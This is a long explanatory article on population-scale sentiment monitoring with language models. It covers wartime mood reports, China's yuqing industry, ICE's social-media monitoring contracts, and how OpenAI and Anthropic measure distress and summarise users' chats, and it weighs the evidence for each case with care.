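# Population-scale sentiment monitoring with language models and the risks of steering public mood

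## What sentiment monitoring is and where it came from

Population-scale sentiment monitoring means gathering what large numbers of people write or say and estimating from it what they think and feel. Governments use it to spot unrest early, and companies use it to track their reputations. For most of its history, people did the listening and summarising. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, can now do much of the reading cheaply. It can also write messages meant to change the mood it has measured. The practice is much older than language models, and most of its difficulties already appear in the early cases.

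### Opinion, sentiment, stance and emotion

Researchers use the basic terms loosely. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviews 227 papers and finds fifteen overlapping concepts for the viewpoint in a text. It also finds that "sentiment analysis" and "opinion mining" often refer to the same task.

An opinion has a holder, a topic, a claim about the topic and often a feeling. Sentiment is only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, usually towards a named target. Stance is whether the author is for or against a claim, person or policy, whatever the tone. Emotion is a particular feeling, such as anger or fear, and emotion inference means estimating it from text or behaviour.

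Suppose a woman in a town with a broken water main posts this on the fourth day: "Still no water. I'm scared the baby will get ill. Please vote for the new mains tonight." Her sentiment is negative, but her stance on the council's plan to replace the mains is favourable. The emotion she expresses is fear, not anger. Her opinion consists of its holder, herself, and her view that the council should replace the mains. A council officer who sees only the sentiment label will wrongly count her as an opponent of the plan.

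Such mismatches are common. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the reverse case, a cheerful sentence from an opponent: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016), Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko published the first set of tweets labelled for both stance and sentiment, and found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helped a program guess its stance but was not enough on its own. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) measures the gap in 4,063 tweets on five topics. Only about 35% of the tweets that favoured their target were positive in tone. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive but 63% opposed atheism, so an analyst who treated positive tone as support would have wrongly reported that most favoured it.

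Sentiment monitoring has another limit that better labelling schemes cannot remove. Daffara and colleagues note that linguists call opinions and feelings "private states", meaning that nobody else can observe or verify them. A program's label is a guess about what a text expresses, and inferring what the writer feels, or would admit to a neighbour, requires a second guess.

### Following a complaint through six steps

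A monitoring system, with or without computers, works in six steps: collect, filter, classify, aggregate, report and act. The town's contractor collects the woman's post by copying public posts from a few platforms. The system misses her neighbour, who has the same problem but telephoned the council instead. The contractor then filters the posts. A rule that keeps only posts containing the word "water" keeps hers but loses a joke from the next street about washing in a bucket. The filter should also remove advertisements and the same text pasted forty times. Next, the contractor classifies her post as negative, afraid and in favour of the new mains.

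Aggregating turns labels into numbers, say 400 posts about water since yesterday, 80% of them negative, most from the eastern districts. An analyst or a program then writes the report the mayor will read, which may be only a line or two, such as "Discontent over the water supply is growing in the east." The report omits the baby and the fact that many of the discontented people want what the mayor wants. Based on it, the mayor can send engineers, post an apology with a repair date, ask the platform to take the complaints down, or send an officer to the woman's door.

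Aggregate monitoring reports only on groups, for example the share of posts that are angry. Individual monitoring attaches a score, label or file to an identifiable person or account, which makes it possible to visit someone at home over a post. The two are technically similar because a classifier usually labels posts one at a time before anyone counts them. An operator who promises only group figures will therefore normally hold individual ones for a while, and the promise protects people only to the extent that the operator then deletes them.

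Measuring mood is also different from steering it. Steering means acting to change what a population feels or believes, whether through messages, ranking (deciding which posts people see first) or removing content. Repairing the water main would also cheer the town up, but by fixing the water supply, so it would be odd to call that steering. The mayor's apology is steering, though few people would object to it, since it carries her name and they can allow for that. Steering becomes covert when the people behind it hide its source, scale or purpose from those it targets. If the mayor's staff posted the same words while posing as forty contented residents, the town would have no way to discount them.

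### The closed loop

When the last step feeds back into the first, the system becomes a closed loop that measures mood, acts on it, measures again and adjusts. Like a thermostat, it responds only to its own sensor. If the mayor's loop aims to reduce negative posts about water, the number will fall if the pipes are mended, but also if posts are deleted or residents learn to keep quiet. The dashboard would show the same drop in each case, so someone would have to check the taps to know whether the water supply had improved.

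Sentiment monitoring does not require a computer. Kirwin's *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45* (1979) studies German wartime propaganda as a two-way process, in which propagandists put out a message, the public responded, and the propagandists reacted to the response. This process had all the parts of sentiment monitoring, though it was slow because it relied on typed reports.

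### Mood reports before language models

The Soviet state ran two monitoring systems side by side. Davies, in *Stalin, Propaganda and Soviet Society during the Great Terror*, describes how party informants in factories and offices passed on what their co-workers said, while the secret police, the NKVD, used agents in every walk of life and opened private letters, copying out whatever touched on politics. Clerks condensed this material into top-secret reports of two to ten typed pages for party leaders, and Stalin seems to have received digests. The compilers nearly always wrote that the majority of the people had reacted in a "healthy" way, then listed the exceptions. A file in the Center for Urban History's *Kharkiv workers on the arrests of Soviet oppositionists in 1929* (1929) follows the same pattern, with a separate heading for positive reactions.

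Davies thinks that compilers seldom invented the hostile remarks in the reports, since the same complaints turn up in letters, diaries and memoirs. But compilers distorted the picture by picking what they imagined their superiors wanted to hear. Rimmel (1999), in *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad* (svodki is the Russian word for the reports), adds that the police looked for dissent, while party officials gained by showing support. Historians can't learn from either kind of report how common a view was. The praise is the least useful part, because it reads like the party newspaper and could have come from believers, careerists or frightened people. Some contemporaries saw this problem. After an assassin killed the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov in 1934, a cleaner at a chocolate factory remarked that the women weeping for him just wanted promotion. Social scientists use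 the term preference falsification for stating in public a view other than the one held in private.

Soviet authorities also used the reports to monitor individuals. Rimmel found many cases in them of people the police had taken in for questioning, "or worse". The public did not see the reports, and scholars from outside the party could read the files only after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

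In Nazi Germany, the SD, the security service of the SS, compiled a regular digest from 1938. The regime's leaders believed that neglecting falling morale had helped lose the war in 1918, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. According to De Gruyter Brill's *Stimmungs- und Lageberichte* (2023), a database of the documents, the reports had up to six headings, from general mood to the economy and public health, and came out three times a week at first and twice a week from May 1940. Peukert (1989) says they were intended only for the top leaders of state and party. The secret police kept a parallel series with the names of people they had arrested, and ordinary Germans saw neither series.

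Some of these reports were surprisingly frank. In 1935 the state police in Hannover wrote to Reinhard Heydrich, the SD's chief, that people hid their opinions so carefully that the public's attitude was becoming hard to assess (*Special Report of the State Police in Hannover to Heydrich*, 1935, Jewish Virtual Library). They blamed fear, the conduct of party officials and restrictions on the press. In 1943 the SD wrote to the party's head office that attempts to make military setbacks look better had largely undermined trust in newspapers and radio, and that people were turning to neutral and enemy news (*SD Report to the Party Chancellery*, 1943, translated in German History in Documents and Images). The compilers added that faith in Hitler himself was virtually unshaken, which may have been true but was also the only safe thing to write.

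In Britain, Mass-Observation, a private research group founded in 1937, had about 500 volunteers who kept diaries or answered open-ended questions. It also paid investigators to note down what strangers said and did in pubs and at public meetings. It published its findings in books, but the people it overheard had not agreed to take part. From 1940 the Ministry of Information commissioned Mass-Observation to help with secret reports on morale. The ministry's Home Intelligence department, under the former BBC producer Mary Adams, also drew on postal censors, chief constables, doctors and publicans. About 100 copies of each report circulated, 25 of them outside the ministry. Adams wanted the reports to gauge morale and to help officials plan publicity and test whether it worked, which is the basic form of a closed loop.

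The ministry also ran the Wartime Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned people in person. In July 1940 the *Daily Herald* revealed its existence, and newspapers attacked the interviewers as "Cooper's Snoopers", after the minister, Duff Cooper. The outcry was about these interviews, in which people knew they were being questioned, while the ministry's eavesdropping went unnoticed.

Opinion polls, which George Gallup began to syndicate to American newspapers in 1935, depend on consent. Pollsters question a sample of people chosen to resemble the population, anyone can refuse to answer, and newspapers print the results. Governments read these polls like everyone else and sometimes commission private ones. Publication carries political risk, and British officials dropped trial surveys with a polling institute in September 1939 because they feared criticism.

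After 2010, social media produced more text than people could read, and analysts applied two existing techniques to it. The simpler one counts words from a list that marks, for example, "excited" as positive and "scared" as negative. This method can score a tweet celebrating a president's departure as praise for him. In the other, people label thousands of posts by hand, and a program called a classifier learns which words and phrases go with each label. Nineteen teams entered a 2016 contest to detect stance in tweets this way, and Mohammad and colleagues later built a simple system that outperformed them all. These classifiers need new labelled examples for each new target or language, whereas a language model can attempt the task from a written instruction.

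Academic groups usually published their results, while commercial groups gave theirs to paying clients. The people who wrote the posts rarely read the results. ChinaFile's *Message Control* names Meltwater, Cision and Brandwatch as international firms that sell such monitoring for brand management. In China, officials call the practice public opinion monitoring (yuqing), and a large industry serves it. Some government buyers there made contractors sign agreements to keep negative findings confidential.

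### Why one report can mend a mistake or bury it

Error correction is the process by which a society notices that a policy or ruler is failing and changes it. A mood report can help a society notice the failure, but it does not by itself change the policy or ruler. An official who reads the report learns both what has gone wrong and who is talking about it, and can act on either.

Britain in July 1940 shows the better use of sentiment monitoring. The government's "Silent Column" campaign was urging people not to pass on rumours, while the courts were punishing defeatist talk. One Ministry of Information report quoted a member of the public: "I'm afraid to open my mouth." This is a chilling effect, in which people say less because they think they are watched. On 23 July the ministry's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940), marked secret, recorded that the government's standing had fallen and listed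 both the prosecutions and the Silent Column among the causes. The same day Churchill told the Commons that the campaign had lapsed and that he had asked for a review of every sentence for loose or defeatist talk (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1940). On 1 August a minister conceded in the Lords that the slogan "certainly did not have the desired effect" (Hansard, 1940).

Churchill was answering an MP's question in open session, so the secret report can't simply be given the credit, although the dates fit and the ministry had noted the same complaints before. The government heard them both privately and in Parliament, and if it had ignored the private reports, it would still have had to answer in Parliament. German leaders had only private reports to worry about. The SD told them in 1943 that disguising defeats had cost them the public's trust, yet by Kirwin's account their propaganda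 still could not even hint that Germany might lose.

A single monitoring report can recommend both responding to the public and suppressing rumours. In February 2020, hours after Li Wenliang's death was announced, a Chinese monitoring company drafted a report on online mood for the central authorities. Li was the Wuhan doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" after he warned of the new coronavirus. According to ChinaFile, the company advised officials to respond promptly to people's demands and acknowledge Li's contribution, but also to identify rumours faster and shut them down.

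## What documents show about state monitoring

The draft report on the public mood after Li Wenliang's death is strong evidence that someone was monitoring it. Most documents are less direct. Researchers have to infer what systems exist from calls for bids, contracts, sales material, files left on open servers and the notices that AI companies publish about customers they have banned. A call for bids shows only that an agency planned a system, and a contract shows that it bought one. Evidence that a system is in use has to come from its output or effects, such as a report, a labelled post, an active fake account or an officer's visit to someone's home.

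### China's market for early warnings

The China Media Project, a research group, traces the yuqing industry to a scandal in 2007. Parents searching for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that had held more than 400 workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than the authorities could contain it. By the next year, state media, private firms and universities were setting up centres to spot stories that might hurt their clients. In 2013 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that local governments made up 57% of the clients. People's Daily Online, an arm of the Communist Party's newspaper, was then about to pass 100 million yuan (about $16 million) in revenue from this work.

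Demand grew again in 2016, when a State Council directive required government units at every level to respond promptly to "public opinion incidents". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) explains that officials took this seriously because superiors treat an incident that gets out of control as a failure of governance, which can damage a career. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices all bought monitoring services. According to procurement records, no single supplier dominates. Agencies hire many vendors, often local ones, and a large share of the vendors are offshoots of official media such as Xinhua and *China Youth Daily*.

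Thousands of offices keep paying for this part of the Chinese system, so they very likely use it routinely. Much of it is less sinister than the word "surveillance" suggests. A hospital that pays for alerts about its own name is doing roughly what a hotel chain does, except that the hospital belongs to the state and may be able to get complaints taken down. The buyer is often the body people are complaining about, and it has good reason to want to learn of complaints before its superiors do.

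### A prompt on an open server

Procurement records seldom show how monitored text is analyzed, but a discovery in early 2025 gave a rare look. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server with links to Baidu, the Chinese search company. The data consisted of articles, each paired with the same instruction to a language model. The China Media Project examined a small portion. The model was to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management", read the article and choose one of 38 categories. The stated purpose was to filter information "for use in public opinion monitoring services". When the researchers gave the prompt to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, it returned a category in a machine-readable format.

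Most of the 38 categories are mundane, such as culture and sports. The prompt ranks military information, "social developments" and current affairs as the highest priorities. "Social developments" covers social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. Examples in the data included a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The only specific example in the category scheme is Taiwan's political situation, listed under current affairs.

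Although the translated prompt uses the word "sentiment", the model was sorting articles by topic and did not have to judge whether a text was angry or whose side its author was on. In the town with the broken water main, this step would filter which posts reach the analyst. The sorting was imperfect, since stories about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under two different headings.

The dataset is better evidence than any brochure because nobody prepared it for customers. It shows someone using a language model, or getting ready to use one at scale, for work that firms used to give to large numbers of people. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source. It also found no official regulation that used the three priority categories, so either a regulator or a company's own staff may have devised them.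 Developers may have labeled the articles to train another model, in which case the files document the building of a monitoring tool rather than its daily operation. The data does not show any official receiving results.

### GoLaxy and the commenting business

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has sold monitoring since long before language models existed. According to Ohlberg, in 2009 it was already advertising a Public Opinion Monitoring System to governments and companies, and it cited the previous year's Sanlu scandal over contaminated milk powder as the sort of crisis the product would help a client detect and contain. GoLaxy became known abroad in August 2025, when *The New York Times* reported on its leaked internal documents, which Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security had found and archived.

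The leak drew attention because it was about steering public opinion. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that use AI to write and spread comments, reposts and likes without a person approving each one. The files also identified fake accounts on Western platforms. Researchers who looked into those accounts found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. The monitoring product, by contrast, is already on the market, and the company's public client list includes military and security bodies. One internal analysis called "intelligent propaganda" a new tool of international political struggle. Ohlberg notes that firms in this trade adopt the party's language to align themselves with its priorities, and the line seems at least partly a sales pitch.

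Products that manage human commenters are much more developed. One, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, choose when and where comments appear, and track the results across several outlets. Beijing Wisdom Star sells a "smart" commenting system whose three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. This focus on supervising staff suggests that people still write the comments. The commenters include paid workers, government employees and a part-time network of 20 million volunteers organised through the Communist Youth League. Many firms sell monitoring and commenting together, so one supplier can equip a local propaganda office both to track public opinion and to try to change it. Procurement records can't show whether the comments change anyone's mood.

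Language models may be more useful to Chinese officials on foreign platforms than inside China, where officials can delete posts and have plenty of people who write good Chinese. On foreign platforms they generally can't censor, and they have few staff with strong foreign-language skills. Ohlberg reports that a growing number of local authorities, even in fifth-tier cities with little international exposure, want suppliers to monitor Western social media as well and to be able to control thousands of fake accounts there. As of April 2026, most working systems still depended on human operators with digital tools.

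### Reading Uyghur and Tibetan

A shortage of human readers has also limited monitoring inside China. Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report in *The party's AI* (2025) that the Chinese government is developing AI tools to analyze public sentiment in minority languages, especially Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The tools would cover text, audio and video, and their stated purpose is to strengthen the state's ability to monitor and control communication in those languages.

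The state funds these models because companies have little to gain from building expensive models for small language groups. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not handle these languages well. For years, people writing in Uyghur had a little protection that Mandarin speakers lacked, because a censor had to find a reader who knew the language. A working model would remove that protection. A poor model that officials trusted could be worse for the writer, since it might mark an innocent post as hostile with nobody to notice the mistake.

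Ryan and colleagues write that the Chinese government is developing these tools and "in some cases already testing" them, which goes beyond planning but does not prove routine use. They also say that China is seeking to use the technology on the same groups in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme, though this remains an ambition. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research, but it draws on procurement documents, corporate filings and job postings that the foundation did not write.

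Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and concluded that the censorship system still relies on people for cultural and political judgement, although AI now does much of the work. The advertisements deserve some weight because a firm has to pay the reviewers it hires, so it has less reason to exaggerate than a firm describing its software to a buyer.

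### What OpenAI saw its users doing

OpenAI can see what its users type, which procurement records do not show. Its *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators wrote in Chinese, kept to mainland business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They looked up think tanks and politicians, and had the model translate and analyse screenshots, some of them announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. They also asked for short comments about Chinese dissident groups, sometimes in the voice of an English speaker named "Thompson", but OpenAI could not find those comments posted anywhere.

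The operators also worked on what they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They used ChatGPT to help write its sales descriptions, and another account in the cluster used it to help debug code that appeared to run the tool. According to the descriptions, the tool would take in posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, find calls to attend human rights demonstrations about China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

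OpenAI could not verify any of this. It saw the claims because someone used ChatGPT to polish them, and a claim in a sales pitch is weak evidence of use. OpenAI also did not see the tool run on its own models. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download, and to software for running it on one's own machine. OpenAI did not know whether or where anyone had deployed the code. Someone using the same account also mentioned models from Alibaba and DeepSeek while debugging other code. The team had used ChatGPT for copy editing and programming help. The ban ended that, but it could not stop anyone from running a Llama model on their own computer.

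The second report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), from October, covers several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan platforms including X, TikTok and Reddit for ethnic, religious and political content and for what the user described as extremist speech. Another asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people whom the authorities had classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The proposal did not define that category. The model would track individuals' movements and would not need to assess their opinions.

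The user did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring in either case, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government used either tool. Other users tried to use the models for profiling. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' identities.

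Both reports document plans, along with one tool under construction. OpenAI calls the October cases a limited snapshot, chosen from accounts it had banned, and says the activity appeared to come from individuals using ChatGPT rather than from an institution adopting it. The company also presents the cases as support for what it calls democratic AI, an argument it had already made to the US government that March. That is no reason to doubt the cases, but it gives OpenAI an interest in which ones it publishes.

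### ICE and the "negative references"

American agencies must publish much of what they buy, so the public can follow a single programme for years. In 2020, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, hired Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor, for online threat monitoring. HigherGov's *70CMSW20C00000001*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, gives a potential value of about $5.5 million, later raised to $6.0 million, and an end date in September 2025. It also lists subcontractors that HigherGov identified from invoices, so firms were billing for work. The programme ran under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

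The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (February 2025) reported that the agency was looking for a new contractor, using a document nearly identical to the one from 2020. ICE gave as its reason that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over the previous two years. It said many of the threats began on social media and had since spread to physical attacks on its facilities and on employees' homes.

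ICE asked the contractor to analyse sentiment, "positive, neutral, and negative", over a day, a week or a month. Regular reports were to include the number of threats against leaders, employees and facilities, and the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media". The list of tasks does not define a negative reference. The total would include a man's promise to burn down an office, but also a woman's post that agents took her husband and that she hates them for it. ICE's request gives no reason for including her post in a threat report. ICE might answer that a surge of hostility is an early sign of danger, and it did ask for changes in the volume of posts as "contextual intelligence". A count of posts near a particular building might serve that purpose, but a national total of negative references is a poor guide to who will attack someone.

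The same request covers monitoring of individuals. Once a contractor had identified a threat, it was to supply whatever it could find on the person, including name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. Signs of danger included "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies. Contractors could use only publicly accessible sources, and could not interact with the people who had posted or use a real person's identity online. ICE also wanted them to determine which websites a user had visited before making a threat, and it is hard to see how a firm could do that within those limits. The platforms to be watched included Vine and StumbleUpon, which had both closed years earlier. Buyers evidently copy old lists of requirements, and some of the demands may never have been met.

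By May 2025 ICE had revised the work statement. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) lists nine platforms in the new version, including Bluesky and Reddit, and reports that the contractor was to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. This shifts the monitoring from measuring the tone of a crowd to inferring one person's emotions. In June, ICE's notice *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025) gave small businesses a week to describe their abilities in five pages or fewer.

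The purchase followed on 22 September. HigherGov's *47QRCA25DS654-70CMSD25FR0000140* (2025) records an order to Amivero, a Virginia company, worth up to $8,186,089 over three years, after 16 bids. ICE had committed $3.4 million of it. HigherGov estimates an average of 16 full-time staff. That is too few to read "all social media activities", the work statement's phrase, so either software does most of the reading or most posts go unread. The order's official description mentions threat mitigation, monitoring and vulnerability assessments but not sentiment. The claim that ICE bought the ratings therefore relies on the earlier work statement, which is good evidence but not the contract itself.

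At the same time, ICE had a separate five-year, $5.7 million contract for AI-driven social media monitoring software, according to federal procurement records covered by Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025) records that in October 2025 the agency also sought analysts to search databases and social media for the addresses, vehicles and associates of particular people. This was a request for information, so it shows only a plan.

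### From the work statement to the doorstep

*Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, published on 1 December 2026 by the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the documents together. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes it on the programme's stated aim of finding "potential threats and dangerous activities that can disrupt" the agency's lawful work. Disruption is much broader than threats, since a neighbour who posts that agents are parked outside a school might well disrupt an arrest without threatening anyone.

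The investigation also drew on ICE's August 2025 privacy assessment. According to the assessment, people whose posts the contractors capture receive no direct notice, and they can avoid collection only if they stop posting or restrict who can see their posts. This is close to an official description of a chilling effect. YAC News reports that, according to the assessment, every tool also searches for "threat-based keywords". If so, the sentiment figures are flawed, because a search for threatening words will mostly return hostile posts, and counting the negative references among them would reveal almost nothing about what the public thinks of ICE.

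Evidence of use comes mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of August 2026, which cited federal documents, contractors and former agents. According to YAC News's summary, ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by the agency's own staff, coordinated much of a campaign against online critics. Its contractors prepared daily reports and dossiers on the people they flagged. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) recounts how two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she was working at a polling site in June. They handed her a written warning about a post in which she had named the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They wanted her to delete the post and sign the warning, but she refused. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent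 department, later alleged that she had posted the agent's home address, which she denies. She has reportedly not been charged.

Individual monitoring is in use, according to the Journal's sources and Gonyea's account. The sentiment ratings have been bought, or very probably bought. Gonyea's case doesn't show that the ratings are used to monitor individuals, because her post could have drawn attention for naming an agent, without a classifier.

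The department calls the allegation that it is suppressing speech "categorically FALSE" and says its subpoenas arose from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' private details. It reports that since Donald Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, vehicle attacks by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%. Threats against officers are serious, and any police force would look for them. But the department withheld the yearly number of death threats when reporters asked, which makes the percentage hard to interpret, since a rise from one threat to 81 is also 8,000%. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* notes that a press release making the claim offered four examples, including a possible death threat in a Spanish-language video and a man who called officers Nazis and said he would observe, tail, record and report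 them.

Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved people being rude about ICE, and "nothing that comes close to true threats". Neither her clients nor the department's examples are a random sample. The department has the yearly count, which would help settle the argument.

### Where the documents mislead

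Sales claims are the easiest to discount. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *United States* (2025) relays a report that Zignal Labs, whose platform ICE bought, processes more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages. "Processes" could mean that a model weighs each post or that a program checks each one for a keyword, and the contract price does not show which. GoLaxy claims that DeepSeek's models made its monitoring more effective, but without a published test that would let a buyer check this. Opponents' figures need the same care. X's head of product alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, and Ohlberg repeats the figure without vouching for it.

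Contracts can make monitoring look more extensive than it is, because an office can pay for a service and ignore it. ICE required its contractor to deliver daily, weekly and monthly reports "even when there is no reportable activity", so a large number of reports would prove only that the contractor had met its deadlines. Contracts can also miss monitoring, because an agency whose own staff run a downloaded model on its own computers may leave no record of a purchase.

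The documents that emerge from closed states are also a skewed sample. Ohlberg points out that Chinese military and intelligence units typically don't disclose detailed procurement, while lower-level offices do. The public record therefore includes many hospitals and local bureaus but very little from the agencies where the stakes are highest. TRS, a listed Beijing company, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers, but outsiders don't know which of its products the ministry uses. OpenAI's cases overrepresent careless operators, because the company can catch someone who uses its chatbot to edit a surveillance proposal but not someone who does the same work on a local copy of Llama.

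More documents are public about ICE than about any Chinese buyer, mostly because of American disclosure rules, so the difference doesn't show that the United States monitors its critics more than China does. Those rules also have limits. The public can read ICE's request and see the price, but ICE required the contractor to mark every report "Law Enforcement Sensitive" and have its staff sign non-disclosure statements. Soviet citizens had no way to request the reports about them, whereas Americans can at least file a request, as Gonyea has for the evidence behind her warning.

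## What platforms and AI companies disclose about reading users' moods

ICE's contractors could use only what anyone can see online, but the company that runs a platform sees much more. If the woman with no water posts about it once, her platform also records how long she lingered on an article about infant stomach infections (the dwell time) and the angry face she left under the mayor's apology. It also holds her messages to her sister, unless the service encrypts them so that only the two of them can read them. If she then asks the platform's AI assistant whether boiled rainwater is safe for a baby, the company also has a record of her fear in her own words.

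People write posts for an audience, unlike chats with an assistant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, before her death at 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. No outside monitor could have seen those conversations.

Encryption does not keep every message from Facebook. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares versions of the company's privacy policy. The revised policy covers a user's prompts, the assistant's replies and any feedback. It also covers what other people tell the assistant about that user, including messages the user sent them. If someone pastes a friend's encrypted message into the assistant to ask how to answer it, Facebook can keep the message.

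According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but nobody was searching chats for self-harm or distress. The company now does, and has published some of the results.

### OpenAI's count of users in distress

The main figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) and are shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put that group at more than 800 million at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million but no new shares, and by October 2026 OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reported 1.2 billion users. The last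 column below therefore assumes that the 2025 shares still hold, which nobody outside the company can confirm.

| What the chats indicate | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
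| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The shares of messages are lower (0.01% for psychosis or mania, for example) because people in crisis also write about other things.

These are estimates of what texts indicate, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It notes in a footnote that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 0.07% figure for psychosis or mania equals 700 users in every million. If the detector wrongly flagged just one unaffected user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1,400. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so the figure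 could be several times too high or much too low.

More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's work, and they rated the chatbot's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI also reports that its new model gave compliant replies in 91% of a set of hard conversations about suicide, up from 77%. In an addendum to the model's safety documentation, OpenAI cautions that it built such tests to be difficult, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Neither the clinicians' ratings nor the test scores measure how often the detector flagged the right person.

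*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, ran emotion classifiers over participants' chats and compared the results with their answers to questions about their well-being. People who used the chatbot longest were more likely to report emotional dependence, and the classifier results were consistent with this. A more engaging voice triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more often than a neutral voice did, but this was not true of the classifiers for users' messages. A mood score computed from a whole chat may therefore partly measure the chatbot's personality.

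Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts by conversation, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that 0.076% of Claude conversations have severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and that distortion actually occurred in 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first share would mean about 76,000 conversations, and another estimate in the paper would mean 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled but not for labeling errors that lean in one direction, so the true share could fall outside it.

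Companies also read users' moods to find faults in their products. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations and catch the model's mistakes partly from subtle shifts in the user's tone.

### How Clio summarises chats

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats, which can include personal details. A woman asking about rainwater, for example, might mention her town and a baby's name. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in detail.

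Clio has a model read each chat and answer a set question, such as what task the user wants done, with an instruction to leave out private details. For a chat about bathing a baby in rainwater, it might write "find safe water for an infant during an outage". Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to summaries with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so a group about bathing babies in rainwater would be removed if only a handful of people had asked about it.

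For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and short description, again with instructions to omit private information. Another model audits the descriptions and deletes any group whose text still identifies someone. Clio arranges the remaining groups into a tree of broad and narrow topics, and analysts see the results only after this step. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

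To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. That is a good result for topics, but it is little evidence of accuracy on moods, where sarcasm is a known source of error. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data.

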